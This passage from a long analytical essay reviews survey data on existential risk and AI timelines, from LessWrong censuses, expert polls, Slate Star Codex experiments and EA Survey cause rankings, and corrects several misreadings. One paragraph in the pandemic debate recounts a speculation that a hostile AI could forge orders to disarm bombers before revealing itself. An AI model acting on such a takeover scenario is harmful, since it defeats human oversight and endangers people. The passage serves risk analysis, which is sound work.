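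The 2014 figures for catastrophic risk make sense if they record the chance of survival. *2014 Survey Results* labels the variable "P Global Catastrophic Risk" and reports a mean of 72%, a median of 80% and quartiles of 55% and 90%. The median and quartiles were the same in 2012, when Alexander labelled the item "No catastrophic risk". If the 2014 answers were probabilities of catastrophe, the median estimate would have risen from 20% to 80% in two years, and nobody remarked on such a change.

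Alexander's comments changed with the label. In 2012, when the label included the word "No", he listed catastrophic risk with cryonics and many worlds in a group of science-fiction beliefs that went together. In 2013 the label became "Global catastrophic risk", and he and Ozy found it weird that people with those beliefs seemed less likely to expect a catastrophe. They were surprised again in 2014. Most likely, respondents' opinions had stayed the same and Alexander and Ozy misread the results because of the new label. Commenters on the 2014 post mostly discussed other matters, such as sexual orientation and calibration, and seem not to have noticed the mistake.

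With the sign corrected, supporters of MIRI's mission thought catastrophe more likely than other readers did. This agrees with the 2011 finding that devoted readers gave lower odds of survival. The relationship was modest. Each extra point of support on the five-point scale went with an answer about four points lower on the survival question, and support accounted for only 3% of the variation in answers. As in 2011, the direction of causation is unclear.

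Reversing the sign creates a smaller oddity. Belief in man-made global warming had a correlation of 0.096 with the same variable, so people who accepted global warming were apparently more optimistic about reaching 2100. Typing errors alone could explain this, because anyone who typed both answers as decimals would land at the bottom of both scales and make the answers look related. About fourteen such people among the 1,377 who answered both questions would be enough to produce the whole correlation.

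The 2014 file contained errors of this kind. One reader found that people with very low scores on the ten factual questions also seemed to give many worlds almost no chance, and realised that they had probably typed fractions instead of percentages. When he dropped the 30 lowest scorers, the relationship between accuracy and belief in many worlds reversed. The result for MIRI's mission is more reliable because people rated the mission from 1 to 5, so they couldn't make the same mistake.

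### The argument about pandemics

Every year, readers noticed that the forum talked mostly about AI, although more survey respondents picked pandemics. In 2012 one reader calculated that almost a third of respondents had picked one of the two kinds of pandemic, and wondered whether the community's discussions of existential risk were "somewhat misallocated". In 2014 a reader complained that pandemics had come first again and that, as far as he knew, the community had done almost nothing to prevent them. He resolved to do more about it in the coming year than post another comment. Someone joked in reply that LessWrong should increase the other risks by making more AIs.

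Respondents' reported donations support the complaint. In 2014, the 1,011 people who answered reported giving MIRI and CFAR an average of $512, or about $517,000 in total. Gifts to all other charities concerned with existential risk came to about $61,000. Even if all of that had gone to preventing pandemics, MIRI and CFAR would have received eight times as much. A few large donors must account for most of the money, since at least three-quarters of respondents gave nothing to either group. Some of CFAR's share also had little to do with AI.

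The main defence was that pandemics already had plenty of money and experts. A commenter cited research by the charity evaluator GiveWell and recalled that the United States alone spent around $6 billion a year on biosecurity, far more than anyone spent on the risks of AI. On this argument, an extra LessWrong reader would add very little, and should leave pandemics to the World Health Organization and look for neglected risks. The respondents' jobs support this to some extent, since 625 of them worked in computing in 2014 and only 61 in biology or medicine.

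Another reader replied that "money can be donated", which needs no training in biology, but this didn't address the claim that the field was already well funded. To show that the money should go to pandemics, a donor would need to know how much an extra dollar reduces each risk, and respondents to the disaster question picked only the most likely one. Someone else suggested that effective altruists were already helping, because better clinics in poor countries might have stopped AIDS or Ebola from spreading so widely. The person who had complained accepted this but thought there must be faster ways to prevent a pandemic than reducing poverty.

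Other readers questioned the vote for AI. In 2013 one asked how anybody could rank unfriendly AI above biotechnology and nanotechnology. He argued that long before a machine could act on its own, malicious people would have less advanced AI tools that could help them design a plague or a swarm of self-copying machines. If he is right, AI could contribute to a catastrophe that the census would count under another heading.

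The person who replied to him discussed only nanotechnology, and thought a swarm released by accident would be fairly easy to stop. Its designers would have built it to run on one source of energy or one material, and it would die out when that was gone. Even a swarm that kept spreading would travel more slowly than a radio message calling for bombers. A hostile AI could foresee the bombers and, before it showed itself, forge orders to take them apart for maintenance. This is a reason to fear an opponent that can plan, but it is less convincing as an answer to the biological half of the question. An engineered virus can't plan either, but it already has billions of available hosts, and the people who release it can plan.

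Someone replying to the 2012 complaint made a better case for the forum's priorities, pointing out that the disaster question doesn't measure existential risk in Bostrom's sense. A reader could vote for pandemics as the disaster most likely to kill most people and still donate to MIRI, believing that survivors of a plague would eventually rebuild but that a hostile AI would leave no survivors. The census had no question on which disaster was most likely to be permanent, so it can't show how many pandemic voters held this view.

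## Expert polls of the same years, 2008 to 2013

Four polls of specialists from these years cover mostly the same topics as the early censuses. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that Bostrom directed, organised one in 2008 and another in 2011, and Bostrom co-wrote a third in 2012 and 2013. The fourth came from a conference for people trying to build AGI.

### The 2008 survey of catastrophic risks

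In July 2008 the institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks and passed round an informal questionnaire. Participants guessed the chance that various disasters would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people or all of humanity before 2100. Their median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%, according to Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The medians for each cause were as follows:

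| Cause | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 1% | 0.03% |

The 19% covers only extinction, while the 20% in the 2009 census covers catastrophe more broadly, so the participants would probably have given a higher figure if asked the census's question. They were apparently more pessimistic than LessWrong's readers, and far more pessimistic than the specialists in the 2022 tournament, who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%.

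There are good reasons not to rely on the 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom don't give the number of respondents. They excluded blank answers, but some respondents may have meant zero, and counting those blanks as zeros would lower the medians. They also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total when a risk is broken into parts. People who attend a conference on catastrophic risks presumably also worry about them more than most.

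The breakdown is more useful because it separates disasters by severity, which the census's vote did not. The median estimate for a disaster that kills a billion people was twice as high for an engineered pandemic as for AI, but the median for extinction was two and a half times as high for AI. Participants seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, while a plague would usually leave survivors. A LessWrong reader suggested the same view in 2012 to explain how someone could vote for pandemics and still donate to MIRI. A billion people were about 15% of the world's population in 2008, so the census's threshold of 90% falls between the table's two columns, and the table can't show which risk would rank first at that threshold.

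The Oxford survey and the LessWrong census are harder to reconcile on nanotechnology. Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction in the Oxford survey, but only 4.2% of respondents to the 2011 census picked nanotechnology. The two groups probably just disagreed, since the different death thresholds don't explain the gap. The Oxford survey's median probability that these weapons would kill a billion people was also high.

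### Dates from two small conferences

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported the answers of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington in March 2009. Seventeen of them were doing AI research. Their median date for a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, was 2040. They gave a 10% chance by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2075.

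The same people gave quite different dates for other kinds of human-level ability. Their median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for the work of a third-grade pupil and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. They also disagreed about the order. One thought that Nobel-quality science would come before the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its mental superiority to pass. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, when participants asked which version of the test was meant, the organisers told them to think of an hour-long conversation, since a chatbot might get through five minutes.

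Goertzel and his co-authors also asked how likely such a machine was to turn out badly for humanity if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built it. Four of the 21 respondents put the chance above 60% in all three cases. Others gave much lower figures, and most thought the risk depended on the builder.

The Future of Humanity Institute polled its Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011 and got 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. Its questionnaire had a stricter definition of human-level machine intelligence. The machine had to be able to replace people in "virtually all cognitive tasks, including those requiring scientific creativity, common sense, or social skills". Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, give these dates, on the assumption that no global catastrophe halts progress:

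| Chance of human-level machine intelligence | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 |
| 90% | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 |

AI Impacts lists 2015 as the lower quartile in the first row, but that was the earliest answer anyone gave. Two of the 35 respondents thought such a machine would never exist, too few to affect the middle row much.

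Many attendees gave high probabilities to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one, so the group did not divide into optimists and pessimists. A month before IBM's computer Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against the show's best human champions, the median attendee gave it a 64.5% chance of winning, and it won. That single result is very little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2050. Sandberg called the poll "a small study of a self selected group" in his blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (posted as Anders3, 2011).

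### Müller and Bostrom's poll

The largest of the four polls ran from November 2012 to May 2013. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford in 2012, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They received 170 replies (31%). They counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each, so the number of people was slightly smaller.

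The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents were asked to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" and to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Chance of existential catastrophe |
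|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 18% |

The figures are medians, except in the last column, which gives means. The dates leave out everyone who ticked "never". Seven people did so for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. Counting those 28 as later than any year would move the 90% median to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, so 2075 is too early as a median for all 170 respondents.

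### Eighteen percent of what?

The 18% for existential catastrophe is an average probability. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", and they state that the published percentages are means. The results for individual groups also suggest this. If all 26 Greek respondents answered, their 6% can't be a share of respondents, because one person would be 4% and two would be 8%. The same is true of the 8% for the 29 most-cited authors and the 18% for the 43 philosophers and theorists.

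Press accounts reported the average probability as a share of experts. Naked Security's *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an 'existential threat'* (2015) said that 18% of experts held this belief. It then argued that if everyone who hadn't replied was an optimist, one prominent researcher in twenty would still expect disaster, which repeats the mistake. Another article, *18% of experts claim AI will likely lead to end of humanity*, took the figure from Naked Security and added the word "likely" in its headline. The average could be 18% if no respondent thought a catastrophe likely, or if a fifth were nearly certain of one and the rest dismissed it. Müller and Bostrom posted the raw answers online, so reporters could have counted how many respondents thought a catastrophe likely.

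The average also depends on who replied. The combined average was about 22% for the conference groups, which supplied 115 of the 170 replies, and about 7% for the two technical groups. Alexander split the results similarly in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, giving roughly 20% for people in speculative fields and 7% for ordinary AI researchers.

No census figure from these years corresponds to the 18%. Respondents to the expert poll had to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, and were asked about its effect "in the long run", with no 2100 deadline. Someone who answered 18% but gave HLMI only a 50% chance of ever arriving would put the overall risk at 9%. The 16.5% in the 2011 census is the share of respondents who chose AI, not a probability, and it is close to 18% by coincidence.

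### Why the census dates were later

The median singularity date was 2080 in the 2011 census and 2090 in the 2014 census, 30 to 50 years after the experts' median dates for HLMI. But the answers overlapped a good deal. A quarter of Winter Intelligence respondents gave 2080 or later as their date for even odds, and a quarter of 2011 census respondents dated the singularity to 2050 or earlier.

The experts' assumption that nothing halts progress accounts for only a few years of the gap. Someone who accepts Müller and Bostrom's overall medians for HLMI, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, and LessWrong's 20% risk of catastrophe by 2100, or about 0.25% a year, would put the chance of a catastrophe between 2013 and 2040 at about 6.5%. Dropping the assumption would then lower the chance of HLMI by 2040 from 50% to 47% at worst. After 2040 the chance rises by about a percentage point a year, so the date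 for even odds moves back about three years. The Winter Intelligence dates are more spread out, and the same calculation moves that date back by up to 13 years.

A large war could delay AI without killing 90% of humanity, so the true effect may be bigger. But from 2012, census respondents were asked to assume that a singularity would occur, which already excludes futures where a catastrophe permanently prevents one. The gap was widest after that change.

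Conference attendance matters more. Müller and Bostrom's overall median of 2040 matches the median of the AGI group, which supplied 42% of the replies. The other groups' medians were 2048 or 2050, so the AGI group alone moved the overall date up to ten years earlier. AI Impacts' overview of early polls doesn't show this difference, and its row for the most-cited authors repeats the medians for the whole poll.

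Even the technical groups may have over-represented people who took the subject seriously. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, to find out whether they were more sceptical, and got three answers. This can't rule out a large bias, because 71 of the 100 most-cited authors didn't answer the questionnaire.

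People outside these circles gave later dates. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares public predictions made since 2000 and finds a median of 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among other AI researchers and 2101 among a very small group of people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. In a 2005 poll of 26 contributors to reports on new technologies, few of whom worked in AI, the median date for machines equivalent to the human brain was 2085. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of those who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never".

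The agreement among the expert polls is weak evidence that they are accurate, partly because they drew on the same few conferences. Grace (2015), in *A summary of AI surveys*, observed that nearly all the polls that asked for probabilities put the 50% date between 2040 and 2050, and thought this was probably mostly because "people talk to each other and hear about similar famous predictions". She still counted the agreement as some evidence of accuracy, since wildly different answers would have shown that such polls were fairly inaccurate.

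The difference in milestone alone could explain most of the gap. Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, which is closer to what many LessWrong readers meant by a singularity. The most-cited authors gave 2050 for HLMI and a 50% chance of such superintelligence within 30 years after that. Adding the two gives roughly 2080, the same as the 2011 census median. For the AGI group, linear interpolation between their 15% chance within two years and 90% within 30 gives a 50% chance after about 15 years, or around 2055. Adding medians is crude, but it shows that the census date was not especially cautious by the standards of senior AI researchers.

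This explanation works only if LessWrong's readers also expected a long wait between HLMI and the singularity. In 2009, most of those with an opinion expected Yudkowsky's sudden leap instead. A reader who held that view and gave 2080 for the singularity would have expected HLMI only shortly before then, decades later than the most-cited authors did. For such readers, the difference in milestones explains very little. Counting them would require a survey that asked the same people for both dates.

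## Surveys of a scattered community, 2016 to 2020

Nobody ran a census in 2015, and by 2016 much of the community had left LessWrong. Alexander was writing on his own blog, Slate Star Codex, and many others had moved to Tumblr, Facebook, Reddit or private groups. A LessWrong user called ingres ran the next survey, which was addressed to both this "diaspora" and the people who had stayed. The organisers posted the invitation on LessWrong and relied on readers to pass it on to friends who no longer visited.

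The 2016 survey drew 3,083 responses, more than twice as many as in 2014. ingres (2016) took this as a sign that the community had "migrated into different communities" more than it had shrunk. But the questions on existential risk and the singularity got only slightly more answers. 1,542 people chose one of the eight listed disasters and 1,233 gave a date for the singularity, compared with 1,386 and 1,177 in 2014. About half of the 3,083 respondents had apparently given up or started skipping questions by that point in the survey. If the 2014 total counted only finished forms, the two totals aren't comparable, and the number of people willing to finish a long survey had grown by perhaps a tenth.

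The survival and disaster questions kept their 90% threshold and 2100 deadline, and the eight named disasters were the same as in 2014. Respondents were still told to assume that a singularity occurs when giving its date, and to leave the question blank if they thought one "so unlikely you don't even want to condition on it". The form still had no definition of a singularity, and ingres advised whoever ran the next survey to add one. The new questions were mostly about cryonics, genetic engineering and unemployment caused by automation.

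### Survival

The median answer to the survival question was again 80%. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* gives a mean of 76.3%, up from 72.1% in 2014, but no quartiles. About 1,400 people answered in each year, so the four-point rise is too large to be chance.

The increase in the mean from 2014 to 2016 may still be an artefact of people typing decimals instead of percentages. The 2016 form asked for the probability that a fair coin comes up heads, so that the organisers could exclude anyone who hadn't followed the rules. The average and spread of the 1,604 answers are what you would get if six people had typed 0.5 and nearly everyone else had typed 50. That makes decimals about fifteen times rarer than in 2011, when 6% of respondents used them. Nobody published the rate for 2014. If it was the same as in 2011, the correction that a reader suggested for that year would raise the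 2014 mean from 72.1% to 76.4%, eliminating the increase. Since the median didn't change either, the 2016 survey is poor evidence that people had become more hopeful.

### More votes for nuclear war, but not for AI

The 2016 results list the change in each disaster's share since 2014, including a rise of 1.0 point for unfriendly AI and 4.8 points for nuclear war. However, the two years' shares were calculated differently. *2014 Survey Results* gives percentages of all 1,503 respondents, including those who skipped the question, while the 2016 shares are percentages of the 1,577 people who answered it. Excluding people who skipped the question makes every share larger, so most disasters seem to have gained votes.

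The last two columns below show each year's results as a percentage of the people who chose one of the eight listed disasters.

| Disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100 | Votes in 2016 | Share as published in 2016 | Recalculated, 2014 | Recalculated, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 355 | 22.5% | 22.4% | 23.0% |
| Nuclear war | 326 | 20.6% | 17.2% | 21.1% |
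| Unfriendly AI | 271 | 17.2% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Environmental collapse | 252 | 16.0% | 15.7% | 16.3% |
| Economic or political collapse | 136 | 8.6% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Natural pandemic | 120 | 7.6% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| Asteroid | 64 | 4.1% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| Nanotechnology | 18 | 1.1% | 3.4% | 1.2% |

Another 35 people wrote in something else.

Unfriendly AI didn't gain, and it fell from second place to third because nuclear war overtook it. The two kinds of pandemic together had 30.8% of these votes, compared with 30.5% in 2014.

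Nuclear war's rise of almost four points would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred, although the largest of eight changes is more likely to look significant by chance. The rise also continued a trend, since nuclear war's share on the same basis was only 13.9% in 2013. The *Analysis* asked whether the cause was the new respondents or the state of the world, and answered "Who knows". The state of the world is at least a reasonable guess, because relations between Russia and the West had been bad since the annexation of Crimea.

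Nanotechnology's share fell by almost two-thirds, the clearest change statistically. It had tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction in the 2008 Oxford survey, but by 2016 hardly anyone in this community ranked it first.

Very few of the people who chose nuclear war can have given money to prevent it, because only six respondents reported donating to charities that work against nuclear risk. They gave $491 in total, while a hundred respondents gave MIRI about $142,000. Readers had complained in 2014 that the community ignored pandemics, and they could have said the same about nuclear war.

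### An earlier singularity

The median singularity year in the 2016 survey was 2080, ten years earlier than in 2014 and the same as in 2011. That was 64 years away, compared with 76 in 2014. The *Analysis* remarked that the median hadn't changed much. This is defensible, since respondents tend to pick round years, but the ten-year drop was as large as the rise between 2011 and 2014.

The published figures are unfiltered, so a single answer of 10 to the power of 20 pulls the mean up to about 81 quadrillion. The *Analysis* doesn't give quartiles, so it isn't clear whether the whole distribution moved or only its middle.

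Part of the move towards earlier dates could come from who answered, since more doubters may have left the question blank. In 2014, 85 people gave a date for every 100 who chose a listed disaster, and in 2016, 80 did. At the 2014 rate, about 76 more people would have given a date in 2016. If all of them had given very late dates, the median would be at what is now the 53rd percentile. Judging by the spread of the 2014 answers, that would make it up to seven years later. This is an extreme case, since some of those who left the question blank were probably just tired.

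The new question on automation asked when most people in the respondent's country would have trouble finding work because of it. The median answer was 2050, thirty years before the typical date for the singularity. This suggests that many respondents expected machines to take over a great deal of human work long before anything they would call a singularity, which is relevant to the gap between the census dates and the experts' dates for HLMI.

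The evidence is indirect, though. Only 1,048 people answered the automation question, and they weren't all the same people who gave a date for the singularity. Those who thought mass unemployment would never come were told to leave the question blank, which the *Analysis* called a flaw. Automation could also put most people out of work without matching them at everything, so 2050 isn't a date for HLMI.

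### Newcomers or changed minds?

Most of the 2016 respondents may never have been regulars on LessWrong. When they listed the communities they belonged to, 837 chose Slate Star Codex and only 354 chose LessWrong, with some choosing both. The published analysis doesn't compare the two groups' answers on survival, disasters and the singularity, although the public dataset would allow it. It does show that the two groups were about equally likely to call themselves effective altruists (41% and 38%).

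The 2011 results offer a rougher test. That year, people with weaker ties to the site gave higher odds of survival, were less likely to choose AI and expected a later singularity. If the 2016 survey had simply added many casual readers like these, AI should have lost votes and the expected date of the singularity should have moved later, but neither happened. The higher mean estimate of survival fits this explanation, but typing errors can explain it too.

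So either some people had changed their minds or, quite likely, the new respondents weren't casual readers. The survey was designed to reach people who had left the forum, and many of them knew its arguments well. Later that year, Alexander ran an experiment on his blog's readers. Only about 2% had never heard of the debate over AI risk, and 60% said they knew it at least fairly well (Slate Star Codex, *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, 2016).

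People also had a good reason to change their predicted dates after March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Many people had expected computers to need another decade to win at that level. The victory might have led respondents to expect the singularity sooner without making AI their first choice on the disaster question, but the published results contain no evidence linking the earlier date to AlphaGo.

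Following the same individuals from one survey to the next would have settled the matter. The 2014 form had a field for a "public key", a phrase that identified respondents anonymously and could have linked their answers across surveys if they used it again. The 2016 form omitted the field. *2017 LessWrong Survey* (2017) restored it, but two people said they couldn't remember their keys.

### The LessWrong surveys of 2017 and 2020

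The 2017 survey opened in September and was supposed to run until 15 October, but a reader who wanted to share it found that it had expired with ten days to go. The organiser later wrote a post on how to screw up a LessWrong survey. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024), a write-up by a later organiser, lists the number of responses in 2017 as "About 300". No figures from 2017 on survival, disasters or the singularity can be found.

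This was a loss because the 2017 form had a section on AI progress that the organiser had copied from another study as faithfully as possible. That study was probably AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which polled machine learning researchers. One respondent objected that intelligence wouldn't be the main barrier to replacing humans in many occupations, which suggests that the section asked when machines could do various jobs, as AI Impacts had asked the researchers. If so, LessWrong's readers and AI researchers answered the same questions within about a year of each other, and their answers could have been compared without guessing how a singularity relates to HLMI.

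The same respondent also objected to what seems to have been the disaster question. The respondent pointed out that someone who gives all the disasters a one-in-a-million chance can still pick the likeliest, but the choice hardly matters. The organiser replied that people would get frustrated and give up if the survey asked for a probability every time, which was a fair concern given how many had dropped out in 2016.

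There was no LessWrong survey in 2018 or 2019. In 2020 a reader who did not help run the site posted a 32-question form, mainly about demographics. The announcement, *2020 LessWrong Demographics Survey* (2020), said it was "not a return of the old annual survey". Moderators kept it off the front page, and someone who read LessWrong almost daily never saw it. It got 61 responses. The results post links to the raw answers but gives no averages, and no figure has been published for any of the three questions. Even if the form had included them, 61 people would be too few to continue the series. If AI had kept its 2016 share of the vote, about ten people would have chosen it, and three or four changing their minds would have looked like a large shift in opinion.

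The site's own team had planned a longer survey for about April 2020. COVID-19 delayed it, and the team still planned to run it later that year, but Screwtape lists no such survey. So no figures are available for the survival, disaster and singularity questions between 2016 and the census's return in 2022.

### Concern about AI among Slate Star Codex readers

Alexander's blog had become a much larger source of respondents than LessWrong. Its first survey, in 2014, was closely based on that year's census. The survey form, *SSC Survey* (2014), told readers that they didn't need to fill it out if they had already taken the census and mentioned the blog there. No figures on existential risk from this survey can be found.

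The best published data are from the 2016 persuasion experiment. Alexander assigned about three thousand readers to one of five essays according to the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that advanced AI could be dangerous, and the fifth, a control, was about whether we live in a simulation. The main question was "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?", on a scale from 1 to 10. Half the readers also answered the questions before reading.

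Concern rose by about half a point on average. Afterwards all five groups had means between 5 and 6, close to the middle of the scale. The groups that read about AI were significantly more concerned than the control group, and no essay did significantly better than the other three. A month later about two-thirds of the effect remained, although more than a third of the participants didn't come back for the follow-up.

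This partly answers a question left open by the 2011 census, in which devoted readers were more worried about AI but might have been worried before they arrived. In the experiment, people who knew little about the subject were less concerned (a correlation of 0.47), but that doesn't show which came first either. The groups were assigned by birth date, which has nothing to do with prior opinions, so the difference between the essay groups and the control group must come from the reading. The effect of a single essay was small and may partly reflect politeness. One reader wondered whether the result would hold up if "someone less beloved" than Alexander ran the experiment.

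The experiment also asked how likely several steps towards a disaster were, again on a scale from 1 to 10. These were the averages:

| Claim | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI arrives before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| It becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| It becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
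| A hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

These ratings don't give a reliable probability of catastrophe to compare with the census. If a rating of 5.7 means 57%, multiplying the average ratings given before reading for the four steps that lead to disaster (leaving out the one-year version) gives about 18%. If instead 1 means impossible and 10 means certain, a rating of 5.7 means 52% and the product is 14%. Someone who used 3 to mean "a few percent" would have meant something much lower than either. The product of several averages also generally differs from the average of each person's own product. Even an exact figure would measure the chance of defeat by AI, with no set death toll, whereas the census asked about any disaster that kills nine-tenths of humanity by 2100.

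A rating of concern is still further from a probability, because it can depend on how bad the outcome would be, how soon it might come and whether worrying would do any good. One reader of the data found four people who gave 10 out of 10 for the arrival of human-level AI, for its hostility and for its victory, yet rated their own concern at 1 or 2. Other readers suggested that such people might think capable researchers were already dealing with the problem, or that nothing could be done. Someone who gives AI a 2% chance of killing everyone might just as reasonably rate their concern at 9. So a mean concern of 5.5 fits almost any average probability, and a half-point rise can't be converted into percentage points on the survival question.

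In the blog's regular 2017 survey, 5,500 respondents also gave ratings, this time of how concerned they were about superintelligent AI "as a threat to humanity" and about bioterrorism. They could express worry about both, which the disaster question didn't allow. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) shows the answers only as charts and leaves both questions out of its list of averages. One commenter was surprised by the "middling results on AI risk". About 5,000 respondents allowed Alexander to publish their answers, so anyone can calculate their average ratings from the published file.

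No results on AI can be found for 2018. The next two surveys were larger still. *SSC Survey Results 2019* (Alexander, 2019) reports 8,171 respondents, and *SSC Survey Results 2020* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) reports 8,043. Both posts link to the full results and to the answers of about 7,000 people who agreed to share them, but neither gives a figure for concern about AI.

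## Effective altruists and AI safety researchers, 2014 to 2026

The EA Survey ran through most of the gap in the LessWrong record. It covers effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The movement overlaps with LessWrong, whose 2013 census found 468 effective altruists among its respondents, according to *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* by Hurford, Reese and colleagues. Comparisons between the two surveys are limited because the EA Survey asks which causes deserve resources, while the census asks what will happen.

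### What the EA Survey asks

A volunteer group called .impact ran the first edition of the survey with Charity Science in May 2014. The group later became Rethink Charity, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities eventually took over the survey. In the first edition, 2,408 people opened the form, 1,146 answered whether they could be described as effective altruists, and 813 of them said yes. In 2015, .impact counted 2,352 effective altruists. About 3,000 people rated the causes in 2022 and about 1,850 in 2024.

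Like the census, the EA Survey depends on who chooses to respond. The organisers described the 2015 edition as a convenience sample and warned that it probably wasn't representative. *Announcing EA Survey 2022* offered a small incentive to respond, a $1,000 prize for one randomly chosen respondent to give to charity.

The 2014 form listed ten causes and asked which ones respondents supported. Since 2015, respondents have rated each cause on a five-point scale. The 2022 form asked "how much you think each of these causes should be prioritized by EAs" (effective altruists). A 1 meant no resources, a 2 some resources but not a priority, a 3 significant resources, a 4 a near-top priority and a 5 the top priority. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, report that the options in 2015 and 2017 had slightly different wording but the same meaning.

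The reports on causes from 2017 to 2024 give no probability of catastrophe and no date for AGI, and the main findings of the 2014 and 2015 editions include neither. The closest the reports come to a probability is in 2022 and 2024, when respondents said whether they agreed that ants were more than 10% likely, and more than 50% likely, to have experiences such as pain.

### AI catches up with global poverty

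The table follows AI risk from edition to edition. "Top" means that a respondent rated the cause the top priority.

| Edition | Global poverty | AI risk | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 71% in favour | 41% in favour | Environmentalism 39%, other existential risks 37% |
| 2015 | 37% top | Under 9.4% top | – |
| 2017 | 41% top | 16% top | Other risks to the far future 10% top |
| 2018 | Most top ratings | More top ratings than climate change | Biosecurity 4% top |
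| 2019 | Most top ratings and highest average | Third on both measures | Climate change second in top ratings, fourth on average |
| 2020 | Highest average | Level with research into which causes matter most, in second place | Biosecurity 6% top, nuclear security near the bottom |
| 2022 | Level with AI | Level with poverty | Biosecurity close behind |
| 2024 | 30% top | 35% top | Biosecurity 15% top |

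AI's rise is the clearest trend in the EA Survey. In 2015 its share was at most 9.4%, because poverty came first and the second-place cause had only 9.4%. The share of respondents who wanted no resources to go to AI also fell, from about 16% to about 6% in 2017. *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (2017) compares that 6% with both 2014 and 2015, but respondents in 2014 were only asked which causes they supported, so the 16% must come from 2015.

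As with pandemics in the census, the ranking depends on how the survey divides the causes. One graph in the first release of the 2017 results showed the wrong data, and a reader concluded from it that the long-term future ranked above poverty when AI was combined with other far-future risks. In the corrected figures, those risks together received at most 387 top ratings, compared with 601 for poverty.

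In 2019 the survey also asked people to choose one broad cause. Reducing catastrophic risk and improving the long-term future, which the form combined into one option, came first with 40.8%, and global poverty got about 32%. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports that 85% of people who had rated AI the top priority chose the long-term future option, as did 46% of those who had rated climate change the top priority. When the same survey listed causes separately, poverty had the most support.

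The share of respondents who rated biosecurity, which includes preparing for pandemics, as the top priority rose surprisingly little with COVID-19, from 4% in 2019 to 6% in 2020. Its ratings rose further in 2022, when half of respondents rated it a near-top priority. By 2024 its average rating had fallen, but 47% still rated it a near-top priority and another 15% rated it the top priority.

Reports disagree about how the rating of nuclear security changed after 2020. Elsey and Moss found that it rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, perhaps because of the war in Ukraine. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, describe a peak in 2020 followed by a decline, and also mention the war as a likely cause. Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, so it can't have caused a peak in 2020, and the earlier report's timing makes more sense. Both accounts are consistent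 with a fall between 2022 and 2024.

Respondents in 2024 were divided over climate change, with 35% wanting it to be a top or near-top priority and 38% thinking it should get only some resources or none. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) reports that at least half of respondents wanted significant resources for each cause on the list, even the lowest-rated ones.

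### Engagement and LessWrong membership

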